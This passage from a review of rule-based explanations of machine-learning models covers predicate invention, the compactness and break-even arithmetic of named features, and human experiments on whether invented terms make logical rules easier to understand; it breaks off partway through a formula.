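The more relevant explanations may not be the more comprehensible ones. The ordering captures King's first thought, about relevant terms, but not his second, about related ones. Conditions *r* and *s* together require a positive Ames test and a negative *Salmonella* test, yet the Ames test normally uses *Salmonella* bacteria. A toxicologist would want to know how both can hold. Since both results have level 4, the combination counts as fully relevant. Srinivasan and colleagues do plan to include finer-grained relevance, including combinations of terms that an expert considers irrelevant.

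### Later work by the group

*Composition of Relational Features with an Application to Explaining Black-Box Predictors* (Srinivasan, Baskar and colleagues, 2022) does not use the expert's levels. It trains a network to imitate an opaque model. Each unit in the network stands for a logical feature composed from the features of the units below it, and the explanation of a prediction is the tree of features beneath the most active output unit. The network can join two features with "and", and can also make two variables refer to the same thing. It can therefore combine "has a short car" and "has a closed car" into "has a car that is short and closed". The 2019 rules could express that feature only if the vocabulary already contained it.

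Two tests used artificial problems with known correct rules. On 300 test trains, the network matched every prediction and its explanations always contained the correct rule, compared with 40% for features picked at random from the active output units. On a chess endgame, 90% of the explanations contained the correct rule, compared with 70% for random selection, and there were 19 different kinds of faulty explanation. An explanation counted as correct if the rule occurred anywhere in its tree, so these results don't show that a reader would pick it out.

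The third test used ten real datasets on whether compounds inhibit the growth of cancer cells. On average, the network agreed with the opaque model on 81% of cases, against 66% for always giving the most common answer. That baseline did better than the network on two datasets. These figures cover whole test sets, so they are not comparable with the neighbourhood fidelities of 2019. None of the three tests involved readers.

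The group's later paper *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) defines intelligibility as a property that emerges while two parties exchange predictions and explanations under a fixed protocol. By that definition, an explanation's form alone cannot determine whether it is intelligible. *Multi-Turn Human-LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol* (2024) implements the protocol for one person and one language model. The model opens with a prediction and an explanation, and the two then take turns, tagging their messages with labels such as "revise", "refute" and "reject".

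## Compactness: when a new feature shortens an explanation

When several explanations have the same fidelity, the obvious alternative to choosing by relevance is choosing by compactness, the total length of an explanation including its definitions. Measuring compactness requires only counting, so an expert doesn't have to rank the background terms, as they would for relevance.

### The break-even condition

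Suppose that a group of *k* conditions occurs *m* times in a set of rules. Written out in full, these occurrences take up *mk* conditions. If we name the group, each occurrence shrinks to one condition, which leaves *m*. We also have to add a definition, with *k* conditions on the right and the new name, called the head, on the left. Naming the group therefore saves length only if

$$mk>m+k+1$$

which rearranges to

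$$(m-1)(k-1)>2$$

The length saved is (*m* − 1)(*k* − 1) − 2, and a negative value means that the name makes the whole longer.

| Conditions in the group | Used once | Twice | 3 times | 4 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 5 | −2 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 14 |

A pair of conditions has to occur four times before a name for it saves anything, while two occurrences are enough for a group of four. A feature used only once never shortens the whole, however many conditions it stands for. It always adds two items, which are the name in the rule that uses it and the same name at the head of its definition. (The earlier comparison of the two train rules left out heads. Without them the 2 in the formula becomes a 1, and a feature used once still adds one item.)

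Srinivasan and colleagues' procedure uses each feature it constructs only once, so its structured explanations are always longer than the single rules they come from, as with the carcinogenesis prediction. A different grouping wouldn't change this, because there is no reason to state the same yes-or-no feature twice in a single rule. A group can recur only across several rules, or within one rule that applies the same relations to several objects.

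A system that explains many predictions produces several rules. If the same three conditions appear in the explanations of ten molecules, naming them saves 16 items across the set. But someone who reads only one of those explanations still has to read the definition, so the name adds two items for that reader.

Programs that shorten sets of rules use the same condition. One of them is Knorf, which Dumančić, Guns and Cropper (2020) describe in *Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis*. It discards every candidate definition whose uses are too few to pay for it, by an inequality that is the one above in different symbols. (The paper has Knorf remove the candidates that "violate" the inequality for useless definitions, but it must mean those that satisfy it.)

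The formula also agrees with an example by Liu, Cerna and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Knowledge Refactoring using Constrained Optimisation*. Its letters stand for arbitrary relations:

```
g(A) ← p(A), q(A,B), r(B), s(A,B)
g(A) ← p(A), q(A,B), r(B), t(A,B)
g(A) ← p(B), q(B,C), r(C), w(A,B)
g(A) ← p(A), q(B,A), r(A), z(A,B)
```

These rules have 20 literals (heads and conditions). The first three share a pattern, in which *p* holds of one object, *q* links it to a second, and *r* holds of the second. Defining this pattern as a new feature replaces three conditions with one in each of these rules, which reduces the total to 18, including the definition. The pattern doesn't fit the fourth rule, where *q* links the objects in the opposite direction. A more general feature with three variables, `aux(X,Y,Z) ← p(X), q(Y,Z), r(Z)`, fits all four rules and reduces the total to 16.

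### Parity

A new feature can shorten an explanation far more when the conditions combine in many ways. An example is the property that an even number of ten yes-or-no features are true. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) works through the same problem with five features.

If the rules use only the predefined features, each rule needs a condition on all ten. Changing any one feature changes the answer, so a rule that left one out would cover both an even case and an odd one. Each rule therefore covers a single combination of values. Half of the 1,024 combinations are even, so the explanation needs 512 rules of ten conditions each, or 5,120 conditions in total.

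With invented features, the rules can work backwards from the last two:

```
even_9_10 ← x9, x10
even_9_10 ← not x9, not x10
even_8_10 ← x8, not even_9_10
even_8_10 ← not x8, even_9_10
```

The pattern continues until `x1` is included. This takes nine definitions, the last of which defines the target property. Each definition consists of two rules with two conditions each, so there are 36 conditions in total. Counting the rule heads as well, the total is 54, compared with 5,632 without the invented features.

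These definitions use "not" and "or", and they express "or" by giving one name two rules. The structured explanations of 2019 allow neither. "Not" is largely a convenience here, because if the vocabulary has an opposite for each of the ten features, we can define an "odd" partner for each invented feature, and 68 conditions are enough. "Or" is necessary, because a rule whose invented features use only "and" unfolds into a single flat rule, so the top level still needs 512 rules. Names can then shorten only the individual rules. For example, we could name all 32 combinations of the first five features and all 32 combinations of the last five. Each name would stand for five conditions and occur 16 times, and the total, including heads, would be 1,920.

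None of this matters to someone who wants an explanation of a single case, because one rule with ten conditions covers that case exactly and the other 511 rules apply to other cases.

### Shorter proofs

Definitions can shorten mathematical proofs just as drastically. The pigeonhole principle states that if *n* + 1 pigeons occupy *n* holes, at least two share a hole. Resolution is a proof method whose only step derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of the pigeonhole principle grow exponentially with *n*. Stephen Cook had shown in 1976 that the principle has proofs of polynomial length in extended resolution, which differs only in allowing new terms to be defined.

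Cook's definition removes the last pigeon and gives its hole to whichever pigeon was in the last hole. Formally, pigeon *i* is "newly in" hole *j* if it was in hole *j* before, or if it was in the last hole and the last pigeon was in hole *j*. If no two pigeons shared a hole before, none do now, and there are *n* pigeons in *n* − 1 holes. Repeating the definition leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is impossible without sharing. Each new term is defined using three terms from the previous stage, so expanding the definitions through *s* stages can produce up to 3<sup>*s*</sup> of the original terms.

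### Predicate invention

Cook had to think of that definition himself. In predicate invention, a program that learns logical rules introduces such terms automatically. These programs belong to the field of inductive logic programming, which *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) introduces. A learner receives background knowledge and positive and negative examples. It searches for rules that, together with the background knowledge, imply as many positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

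The standard illustration, which Cropper and Morel (2021) use in *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, is learning "grandparent" from a vocabulary that contains only "mother" and "father". Without invention, a program can learn four rules:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), mother(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← mother(A,C), father(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← father(A,C), mother(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← father(A,C), father(C,B)
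```

With invention, three shorter ones are enough:

```
grandparent(A,B) ← inv(A,C), inv(C,B)
inv(A,B) ← mother(A,B)
inv(A,B) ← father(A,B)
```

The total falls from 12 literals to 7. A person recognises `inv` as "parent", but to the program it is an arbitrary symbol. As with parity, the saving comes from "or", and it grows with the number of generations. For great-grandparents, inventing `inv` reduces the total from 32 literals, spread over eight rules, to 8.

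Cropper and Morel call an invention useful if it leads to a better solution, which for them means one with fewer literals, and necessary if no solution exists without it. They adapted both definitions from work by Stephen Muggleton and Irene Stahl in the 1990s. "Parent" is useful but not necessary, because unfolding it gives back the four original rules.

Recursive concepts supply the clearest necessary inventions. One comes from Cerna and Cropper (2024), in *Generalisation Through Negation and Predicate Invention*, where the task is to learn when no path leads from one point of a network to another:

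```
unconnected(A,B) ← not inv(A,B)
inv(A,B) ← edge(A,B)
inv(A,B) ← edge(A,C), inv(C,B)
```

Here `inv` means that a path exists. Like "every car from this one to the end is closed", it never unfolds completely.

An invention can also be necessary because of limits on the kinds of rule that the language permits. Cerna and Cropper use the game Zendo, in which players have to guess a secret rule about arrangements of pieces. Suppose the rule is that all the cones are red:

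```
f(S) ← scene(S), not inv(S)
inv(S) ← cone(S,P), not red(P)
```

The second line defines `inv` as "some cone is not red", and the first line negates it. Although `inv` isn't recursive, we cannot unfold it, because "not" would then have to apply to two conditions at once, and the language allows "not" only before a single condition. Without the invented feature, a learner needs one rule for scenes with two red cones, another for scenes with three, and so on.

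### What inventing programs gain

Cropper and Morel tested predicate invention by comparing the learner Popper with Poppi, a version of Popper that can invent predicates. In one experiment, a robot had to learn to move right a fixed number of times, between 4 and 24, starting with only "move right once" in its vocabulary. A single rule for 16 moves has 17 literals. Poppi can define a new predicate for four moves and use it four times, which takes 10 literals in total, as the break-even formula predicts.

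Poppi learned these programs much faster than Popper, but the comparison favored Poppi. Rules could have at most five conditions, so Popper could not express eight moves, and the researchers recorded the maximum time whenever it found no solution. They report that raising the limit to 24 conditions did not help within the two minutes allowed. Predicate invention evidently made the search much easier, though the five-condition limit made it necessary for every task but the shortest.

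They also tested whether allowing invention hurts performance on ten list-processing problems that do not need it. Poppi's accuracy was within a percentage point of Popper's. On the slowest problem, Poppi took 91 seconds and Popper took 48. The paper says that Poppi always took less than twice as long, but its figures show larger ratios on two of the quickest problems, including 0.7 seconds against 0.2 on one.

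Cerna and Cropper's Nopi, another extension of Popper, can also put "not" in front of an invented feature. On 23 tasks chosen to benefit from this, including Zendo rules and properties of networks and sets, Nopi's accuracy was 100% on 22 and 92% on the other. Popper never exceeded 82%. All the systems could negate predefined features, so the gain came from negating invented ones. On other tasks, which needed neither negation nor invention, Nopi did worse than Popper. Nopi has to search a larger space of possible rules, and Cerna and Cropper say the main remaining problem is detecting when a task needs the extra features.

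### Libraries of reusable definitions

A definition that adds more length than it saves in one task may still shorten the total over many. Dumančić and colleagues tested this with a learner that accumulated the rules it found for between 200 and 4,000 practice tasks and used them as background knowledge for new tasks. Before the learner used the rules, Knorf rewrote them by naming recurring groups of conditions, keeping the set of names that made the rules and definitions shortest in total.

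On 130 real text-editing tasks, such as turning a full name into initials, accuracy with the rewritten knowledge was eventually four times as high as without it. Learning took a third less time on these tasks and about 20% less on Lego-building tasks. Neither result supports the abstract's claim that learning times fell by half. After only a little practice, the learner solved slightly fewer Lego tasks with the rewritten knowledge, perhaps because rewriting had removed definitions that were still useful.

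The Lego experiment also had a control in which a simpler program named every repeated group. This saved time but did not raise the number of tasks solved with a lot of background knowledge. So repetition alone is a poor guide to which groups should get names.

Liu and colleagues prove that finding the shortest rewriting is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program, MaxRefactor, beat Knorf on all 196 sets of text-editing rules under the same ten-minute limit, raising the compression rate by 53% on average. Proving that a rewriting is the shortest can take much longer than finding a good one. For one set of 700 literals about drug interactions, MaxRefactor found a version with 630 within five minutes, then needed more than 40 hours to prove that 623 was the minimum.

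Even that minimum is only 11% below the original. MaxRefactor could invent at most two features, and the researchers had drawn the rules at random from millions, so the rules shared less repetition than rules about one topic would. Still, the saving is much smaller than in the parity example.

*Learning Large Logic Programs By Going Beyond Entailment* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) describes another system, Brute, which builds its library before using any examples. Brute constructs every small definition within set limits, then searches for a sequence of these that solves the task, preferring sequences whose output is close to the target. In a robot-planning test with 60 seconds per task, it solved 67% of the tasks on a 10 × 10 grid. Metagol, an older system that also invents predicates, solved 8% on a 6 × 6 grid. Brute's largest program in this test had 69 literals, and Metagol's had 15. Brute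 did worse on the larger grids when it didn't measure closeness to the target, so part of the gain came from that measure.

The features Brute invents do not have to shorten a program. In the paper's worked example, the task is to turn 1 into 4 and 7 into 10, and the vocabulary includes "add one". Brute combines an invented "add two" with an invented second name for "add one", which takes 8 literals. A single rule that adds one three times takes 4. Each invented feature is used once and so adds two literals, but the search needs two steps instead of three. A feature that helps a learning program may therefore make the result harder to read.

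### Who chooses the sub-concepts

Structured induction, in which people choose the sub-concepts, comes from Alen Shapiro's work on chess endgames. The Chess Programming Wiki's page on him lists his 1983 Edinburgh thesis on the method, a related 1986 paper with Donald Michie, and a 1987 book.

In one of Shapiro's chess endgames, a king and pawn play against a king and rook, with the pawn on a7, one square from becoming a queen. Shapiro divided the problem into nine sub-problems on four levels, which introduced eight intermediate features. Each sub-problem had to be solvable with fewer than seven attributes, and each attribute had to be computable from the board in less than a screenful of code. For each sub-problem, the program ID3 then learned a decision tree, a branching series of questions, from classified positions.

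These restrictions also limit the size of the trees. A tree over six yes-or-no attributes has at most 64 endpoints, so nine such trees have at most 576. A single tree over 30 yes-or-no attributes could in principle have a billion. Learned trees are far smaller than these maximums, so the real saving is much smaller than the numbers suggest. Researchers later got a small solution without human help by having a program learn this endgame directly, using rules that allow exceptions. The result was very similar to the structure that came from consulting chess experts.

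The choice of sub-concept can determine whether an explanation gets shorter. Suppose a result is either *x*<sub>1</sub> or the lower of *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, whichever is higher. The first two inputs can be low, medium or high, and the third can be low or high, so a table of all cases has 18 rows. If we first combine *x*<sub>2</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub>, we need six rows to find the lower of the two and nine rows to combine that with *x*<sub>1</sub>, or 15 in total. If we first combine *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>3</sub> instead, the intermediate feature needs five values. The two tables then have 6 and 15 rows, or 21 in total, which is three more than the original table.

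### Description length and its limits

Counting literals is a simple version of a more general criterion, minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. It adds the length of a theory to the length of the extra information needed to recover the data from it, and selects the theory with the smallest sum. Fürnkranz and colleagues note its success in preventing overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data. For an explanation, the sum would be the length of the rules plus the length of a list of neighbours on which the rules and the model disagree. Adding a condition would reduce the sum only if it shortened this list by more than it lengthened the rules. Folding and unfolding don't change the list, so the sums for two such versions would differ only by the length of their rules.

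That length depends on what we count. The table shows the four rules of Liu and colleagues again, this time with the variables counted as well, because a reader has to keep track of those too.

| Version | Literals | Variables | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original four rules | 20 | 28 | 48 |
| With the feature of two variables | 18 | 28 | 46 |
| With the feature of three variables | 16 | 31 | 47 |

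The third version has the fewest literals, but the second is the shortest when variables are also counted. In a larger example from Liu and colleagues, a feature with seven variables reduces six rules from 30 literals to 22 but raises the number of variables from 41 to 70. Its definition states that *p* holds of *A*, *p* holds of *B*, *q* links *C* to *D*, *q* links *E* to *F*, and *r* holds of *G*. No two of these five conditions share a variable. This is close to what Ross King meant by mixing apples and oranges, but Liu and colleagues prove that such disconnected features are always enough to reach the lowest number of literals.

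The starting vocabulary affects the score just as much. Defining "grandparent" using "mother" and "father" takes 12 literals, or 7 with an invented feature, but only 3 if the vocabulary already includes "parent". Changing the vocabulary can even reverse which of two concepts is simpler. Suppose one vocabulary describes toy cars by whether they are short and whether they are closed, and call a car "mixed" if it has exactly one of these properties. "Closed" is then a basic term, while "mixed" takes two rules and six literals. If the basic terms are instead "short" and "mixed", a car is closed if it is short and not mixed, or mixed and not short, so "closed" takes two rules and six literals.

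An object's shortest description in one general-purpose programming language is longer than its shortest description in another by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two languages. This bound is of little use for an explanation with five conditions, because the translator may be much longer than the explanation.

How much a name shortens what someone has to read also depends on whether they already know it. A reader who knows the name doesn't need the definition, so using it *m* times for a group of *k* conditions saves *m*(*k* − 1) conditions, which is positive from the first use. To a chemist, "lactone ring" is shorter than a list of atoms and bonds even if it occurs only once, whereas a layman has to read the list as well as the name. Literal counts and description lengths are the same for both readers, and experiments are needed to find out whether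 either reader finds the shorter text easier.

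## Comprehensibility: experiments with human readers

A school reading test consists of a passage and some questions about it, a few of which a child can answer only by inference. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, test logical rules in the same way. They define the comprehensibility of a set of rules *P* for a population of readers *S* as

$$C(S,P)=\text{mean accuracy of readers from }S\text{ on new cases after studying }P$$

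The study has to be brief, and the readers must answer without looking at the rules again.

Comprehensibility in this sense does not depend on fidelity, because a reader who applies the rule correctly is scored as correct even when the rule's prediction differs from the model's.

### Public and private terms

Muggleton and colleagues call a term public for a population if every member already knows it, and private otherwise. For example, "mother" is public for almost any population, while "lactone ring" is public for a population of chemists but private for one that includes even one layman.

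This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between predefined and invented features, which depends on the background vocabulary and has nothing to do with readers. All four combinations occur:

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Predefined | "Father", in a vocabulary of family relations | "Lactone ring", for laymen |
| Invented | "Mother or father", under the name "parent" | "Mother or father", under the name `p1` |

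The two invented features in the bottom row have the same definition. A reader who works through the definition of `p1` may realise that it means "parent", and can then use what she knows about parents. Muggleton and colleagues call this "recognition" and measure it by how often readers give an invented feature its ordinary name.

### Family relations with and without "parent"

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2017), in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, used this measure to test whether an invented feature makes rules easier to follow. Their participants were cognitive science students in Osnabrück who had all taken a course in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of such rules. Of the 87 who started, three did not finish. The researchers also excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half the questions, which probably raised the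 average scores a little. (Muggleton and colleagues report the same trial again as their first experiment, so the two papers provide only one piece of evidence on this point.)

Each student saw a family tree, a list of facts and the rules for a relation called `p`. There were four such relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. For each one the student answered seven questions, such as whether `p` holds between Bill and Bob, and tried to give `p` an ordinary name. The researchers varied three things:

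- whether the rules used public names ("father", "mother") or private ones (`q1`, `q2`, with two-letter strings for the people);
- whether the rules used an invented feature `p1`, meaning "parent", or did without it;
- whether students had to name the relation before or after the seven questions.

With private names and the invented feature, the rules for "great-grandparent" were

```
p(X,Y) ← p1(X,U), p1(U,Z), p1(Z,Y)
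p1(X,Y) ← q1(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) ← q2(X,Y)
```

The invented feature was called `p1` in every version, even where "father" and "mother" appeared beside it, and no student saw the word "parent" in a rule. The experiment therefore compares an anonymous invented feature with no invented feature. It does not test how much a well-named one would help.

| Relation | Literals without `p1` | Literals with `p1` | Students who named the relation correctly | Their mean score (of 7) | Mean score after a wrong name | Mean score of all 78 |
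|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 | 4.2 |

Schmid and colleagues expected the invented feature to help most where it shortens the rules most. The clearest test is "great-grandparent", which `p1` shortens by three quarters. The benefit there was about 1.6 points out of seven, but only for students who had private names and did the naming last, and the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.09). Both papers describe this as partial confirmation.

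That is a generous reading of the results, which come from four combinations of names and instructions, with about ten students on each side of each comparison. If `p1` made no difference and the four comparisons were independent, at least one would reach *p* = 0.09 about 31% of the time. The introduction to the 2017 paper goes further and states that comprehensibility rises with the compactness that new terms bring, which these results do not establish.

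They do not refute it either. Students averaged 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent", so there was little room for improvement. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the result depends on expertise. In a pilot study with 16 computer scientists at Imperial College London, 13 answered every question correctly, whichever version they had.

Length also doesn't explain which relations were hard. "Ancestor" takes 9 or 10 literals and had by far the lowest scores, while "great-grandparent" had the highest, even though half the students saw it written with 32 literals. "Ancestor" is the only recursive relation of the four, and beginners are known to find recursion difficult. But every student saw the relations in the same order, with "ancestor" last, so tiredness could have lowered its scores, and practice could have raised those for "great-grandparent".

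Public names had a clearer effect than the invented feature. Scores were higher with public names on all four relations, but the difference was significant only for "grandfather" (about 1.6 points, *p* = 0.03), though it came close to significance for "great-grandparent". Oddly, the best-scoring group on "ancestor" had private names and no invented feature.

The trial departed from the definition of comprehensibility in one respect, because the rules appeared again on the page with the first question and students could look things up instead of remembering them. An invented feature might matter more to someone who has to remember the rules, and this trial could have missed that effect.

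### Whether naming a term helps

Students who named a relation correctly scored between 1.0 and 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly, and the difference was highly significant for all four relations. Those who gave "ancestor" a wrong name averaged 3.08, about what random guessing would score, since five of the seven questions were true-or-false and the other two had four possible answers.

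In the pilot study, several of the London students wrote names like "parent" next to the anonymous terms before answering, without being asked. This suggested that finding the name produces the understanding, so Schmid and colleagues expected students to do better if they had to name the relation first.

Telling participants to look for a name for the relation had no general effect on their scores, which suggests that a correct name is mostly a sign that someone has already understood the rules. Muggleton and colleagues concede this possibility, since people who are good at the questions may also be good at recognising the relation. However, telling people to look for a name does not ensure that they find it, so the result doesn't show that recognition is useless to those who achieve it.

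Students' wrong names were often close to the correct one. For "grandparent", many wrong answers were too specific, such as "grandfather" or "grandson", and students who gave wrong names still got about five of the seven questions right. For "ancestor", wrong answers tended to be too general, such as "related", and someone who takes `p` to mean "related" will answer yes far too often.

The researchers' other two hypotheses were about time. As expected, students who took longer tended to have lower scores, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounts for about 14% of the variation in scores. The clock also ran until the last answer, so the recorded time included answering as well as study. Students who gave a relation the wrong name tended to take longer to name it, except for "ancestor", but the difference was significant only for "grandfather" without `p1`. Schmid and colleagues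 suggest that when a reader is slow to name a term, a program could show her some cases in which the term holds.

### Michie's criteria and a made-up chemistry

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses in symbols what it has learned. The ultra-strong criterion adds that the program must teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who has only studied the data.

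In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues tested the ultra-strong criterion on 43 students. The researchers disguised "grandparent" as a chemical property, "exothermic", and turned the family tree into relations between fictitious substances. One group of 22 first saw only examples and tried to work out the rule. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and one got it right. The 21 who had not found the rule averaged 1.76 out of 7 on the test. They then saw the rules that the learning program Metagol had found from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. A separate group, which saw the rules immediately after an unrelated task, averaged 4.33.

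The 4.33 is the safer figure to compare with 1.76, because that group had not practised the test before. But 1.76 is below the score of about 3 that guessing would earn, so many students without the rules must have answered "don't know" or left questions unanswered. Some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to answer, but probably not all of it, since 4.33 and 5.24 are both well above the guessing level.

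Muggleton and colleagues call this the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It is evidence that people can use a rule they could not have found. But the students saw four rules, the number needed to define "grandparent" without an invented feature. So the explanation they used successfully seems to have contained no invented features.

### Alien diets and cognitive chunks

Two experiments by researchers at Harvard and Google Brain come closer to a direct comparison of structured and unstructured explanations. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, told participants that a machine-learning system had studied a group of aliens and worked out which foods each alien liked or which drugs would treat it. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated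 the experiment with more kinds of question. The researchers wrote the explanatory rules themselves, in the style of machine output, and chose aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge of food or medicine.

Both teams studied what they call cognitive chunks, which are combinations of conditions, joined by "and" or "or", that may recur within the rules. The word "chunk" goes back to the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can keep about seven items in mind at once, and that one item may itself stand for several smaller ones. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember until the reader splits them into CIA, FBI and NSA. (In Muggleton's terms, this works because the three agencies are public.)

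A chunk could be explicit or implicit. An explicit chunk has a name and a line that defines it. In an example by Narayanan and colleagues, an alien counts as "windy" if it is coughing or checking the news, and other lines then use the word "windy". An implicit chunk has no name, so each line that uses it repeats "coughing or checking the news" in full.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and assigned 150 to each of six experiments. Two of the experiments were about new concepts, one with recipes and one with medicines. The researchers removed people who failed the practice questions or took more than five minutes over an answer, which left 62 in the recipe experiment and 55 in the medicine experiment. Each person answered 18 questions, which varied in the number of concepts (one, three or five), whether the concepts had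 names, and the task. The task was to choose something the alien would accept, check a given recommendation, or decide whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien were different.

Both teams predicted that names would save time, and both found the opposite. The table gives the estimates for the two domains, with the larger figure first in each cell. (The text and the table of the 2019 paper disagree about which domain is which.)

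| | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed in the experiments on concepts | 77 and 73 | 62 and 55 |
| Extra time for each added concept | 8.4 and 4.6 s | 6.0 and 5.9 s |
| Time saved by leaving the concepts unnamed | 15.3 and 11.8 s | 13.0 and 7.9 s |
| Extra time for each added line of rules | 3.8 and 3.3 s | 1.2 and 1.0 s |

The six seconds per concept in the 2019 experiment are an average over named and unnamed versions. They measure the time needed to deal with one more combination of conditions, named or not, and the row below gives the time added by naming it. They don't show that a concept takes as much work as five or six lines, because readers had to use every concept to reach the answer but could skip most of the extra lines once they saw that those lines didn't apply.

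Names did not significantly affect accuracy in either study. Their estimated effect on accuracy was slightly positive in 2019 and slightly negative in 2018, as one would expect if names had no effect. The instructions put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty would mostly show up as extra time. However, Narayanan and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of concepts in one domain, and they wonder whether harder questions made people concentrate.

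Participants in the 2019 study also rated the questions with named concepts as harder, although the difference was significant in only one domain. Lage and colleagues point out that people who earn a fixed sum per task may prefer questions they can finish quickly.

The analysis of the 2019 experiments on concepts leaves out well over half the recruits. The results describe people who could already follow such rules in practice questions, and readers who find the rules harder might react differently to names.

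### Why names slowed these readers down

These results seem to contradict the hint from Osnabrück that an invented feature may help. On accuracy there is little to reconcile, because none of the experiments found a clear effect of invention. The disagreement is about effort, and here the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Family relations | Aliens |
|---|---|---|
| Invented features per set of rules | One | One to five |
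| Questions about the same rules | Seven | One |
| Largest saving in length | 24 of 32 literals | Little or none |
| Meaning of the feature | Familiar ("parent") | Arbitrary |
| Readers | Students with some Prolog | Paid online participants |

One possible explanation is that the concepts recurred too rarely. In the 2019 experiment, each named concept occurred only twice outside its definition. For a pair of conditions like "coughing or checking the news", two uses don't save enough words to make up for the definition, so the name made the text longer. This explanation has not been tested, because no one has yet varied the number of uses in this experiment.

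Another hypothesis is that readers had no chance to benefit from learning a definition. Every question concerned a new alien with its own rules, so a reader who had just learned what "windy" meant could not use it in the next question. The Osnabrück students, by contrast, could use what they had learned about `p1` for seven questions in a row. An experiment could test this hypothesis by asking ten questions about the same alien and checking whether the disadvantage of names disappears by the tenth.

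Lage and colleagues suggest that definitions made the rules harder to scan. A reader who knows that the alien is coughing can look for the word "coughing". In the implicit version, she finds it in the line that gives the answer. In the explicit version, she finds it in the definition of "windy" and must then search for "windy". Highlighting the relevant words might remove the problem, but they have not tried this. They also mention that one long line may be easier to handle than two short ones, and that the concepts may have been unfamiliar.

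The researchers' figures allow a rough estimate of how much the extra lines slowed readers. Each name added one line, and the average question had three concepts. In the 2018 study, three extra lines would add 10 or 11 seconds, which is most of the 12 to 15 seconds that names added. In the 2019 study, they would add only 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 seconds. Part of the slowdown is therefore probably due to the longer list alone, but the size of that part differs between the two studies. The estimate also doesn't account for names making the remaining lines shorter.

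The names could also be a cause. "Windy" is a familiar word, but its ordinary meaning doesn't suggest coughing or checking the news. A reader who forgets the definition cannot reconstruct it from the word and may be misled, whereas a reader who sees "parent" hardly needs the definition. Neither study compared apt names with arbitrary ones, nor did the Osnabrück trial for its invented feature.

Reusing features more would not necessarily help. Some image classifiers compare parts of a picture with learned example parts, called prototypes, and present the matches as an explanation. In *On the interpretability of part-prototype based classifiers*, people tried to predict the decisions of five such classifiers from these explanations. They were right in 85 to 96% of cases for four of the classifiers and in 49% for the fifth, ProtoPool, whose prototypes can belong to several classes. The study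 attributes the poor result to this sharing. Sharing a feature between classes makes a set of explanations more compact, but here it apparently left readers unsure which class a match supported. The five classifiers also differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only the sharing would provide.

### Explanations that did harm

An explanation can also make people perform worse than they would without one. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021), in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, found this when they tried to teach people a game strategy that a program had learned. They define the explanatory effect of a set of rules as the accuracy of people who studied examples with an explanation minus the accuracy of people who studied examples alone. They call the rules beneficial if this difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

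Three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had produced no consistent effect, probably because many adults already played it well, while the German middle-school pupils in one trial found the explanations overwhelming. Ai and colleagues therefore designed the Island Game, a disguised version in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by occupying all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Every position corresponds to one in noughts and crosses, but the winning combinations no longer appear as lines.

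The program learned separate rules for winning in one, two and three moves. The rules rely on pairs, which in noughts and crosses are two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

1. To win in one move, complete a line.
2. To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
3. To win in three, make a move that gives you exactly one pair, so that the opponent has to block it, and choose it so that the resulting position is a win in two.

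Participants took a test with 15 positions, trained on nine examples and then took an equivalent test. Both groups learned what a pair was and saw the correct answers to the training examples, but only one group also saw explanations in words and pictures. The main analysis covers 58 of the 90 people recruited online, 29 from each group. It uses only people with middling scores on the first test, because those who start near the top cannot improve much.

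People given explanations did better on two-move wins (*p* = 0.028) but no better on one-move wins. On three-move wins, the two groups started at the same level, and then the group with explanations got worse (*p* = 0.005). Only this harm remains significant after correcting for the three kinds of position tested. A parallel trial with students had seven people in one group and two in the other, too few to add anything.

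### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window, which places two conditions on a set of rules, one on how hard they are to learn and one on how hard they are to apply.

For learning, they assume that people search through possible sets of rules much as their program does. The number of possible sets is at most

$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n}$$

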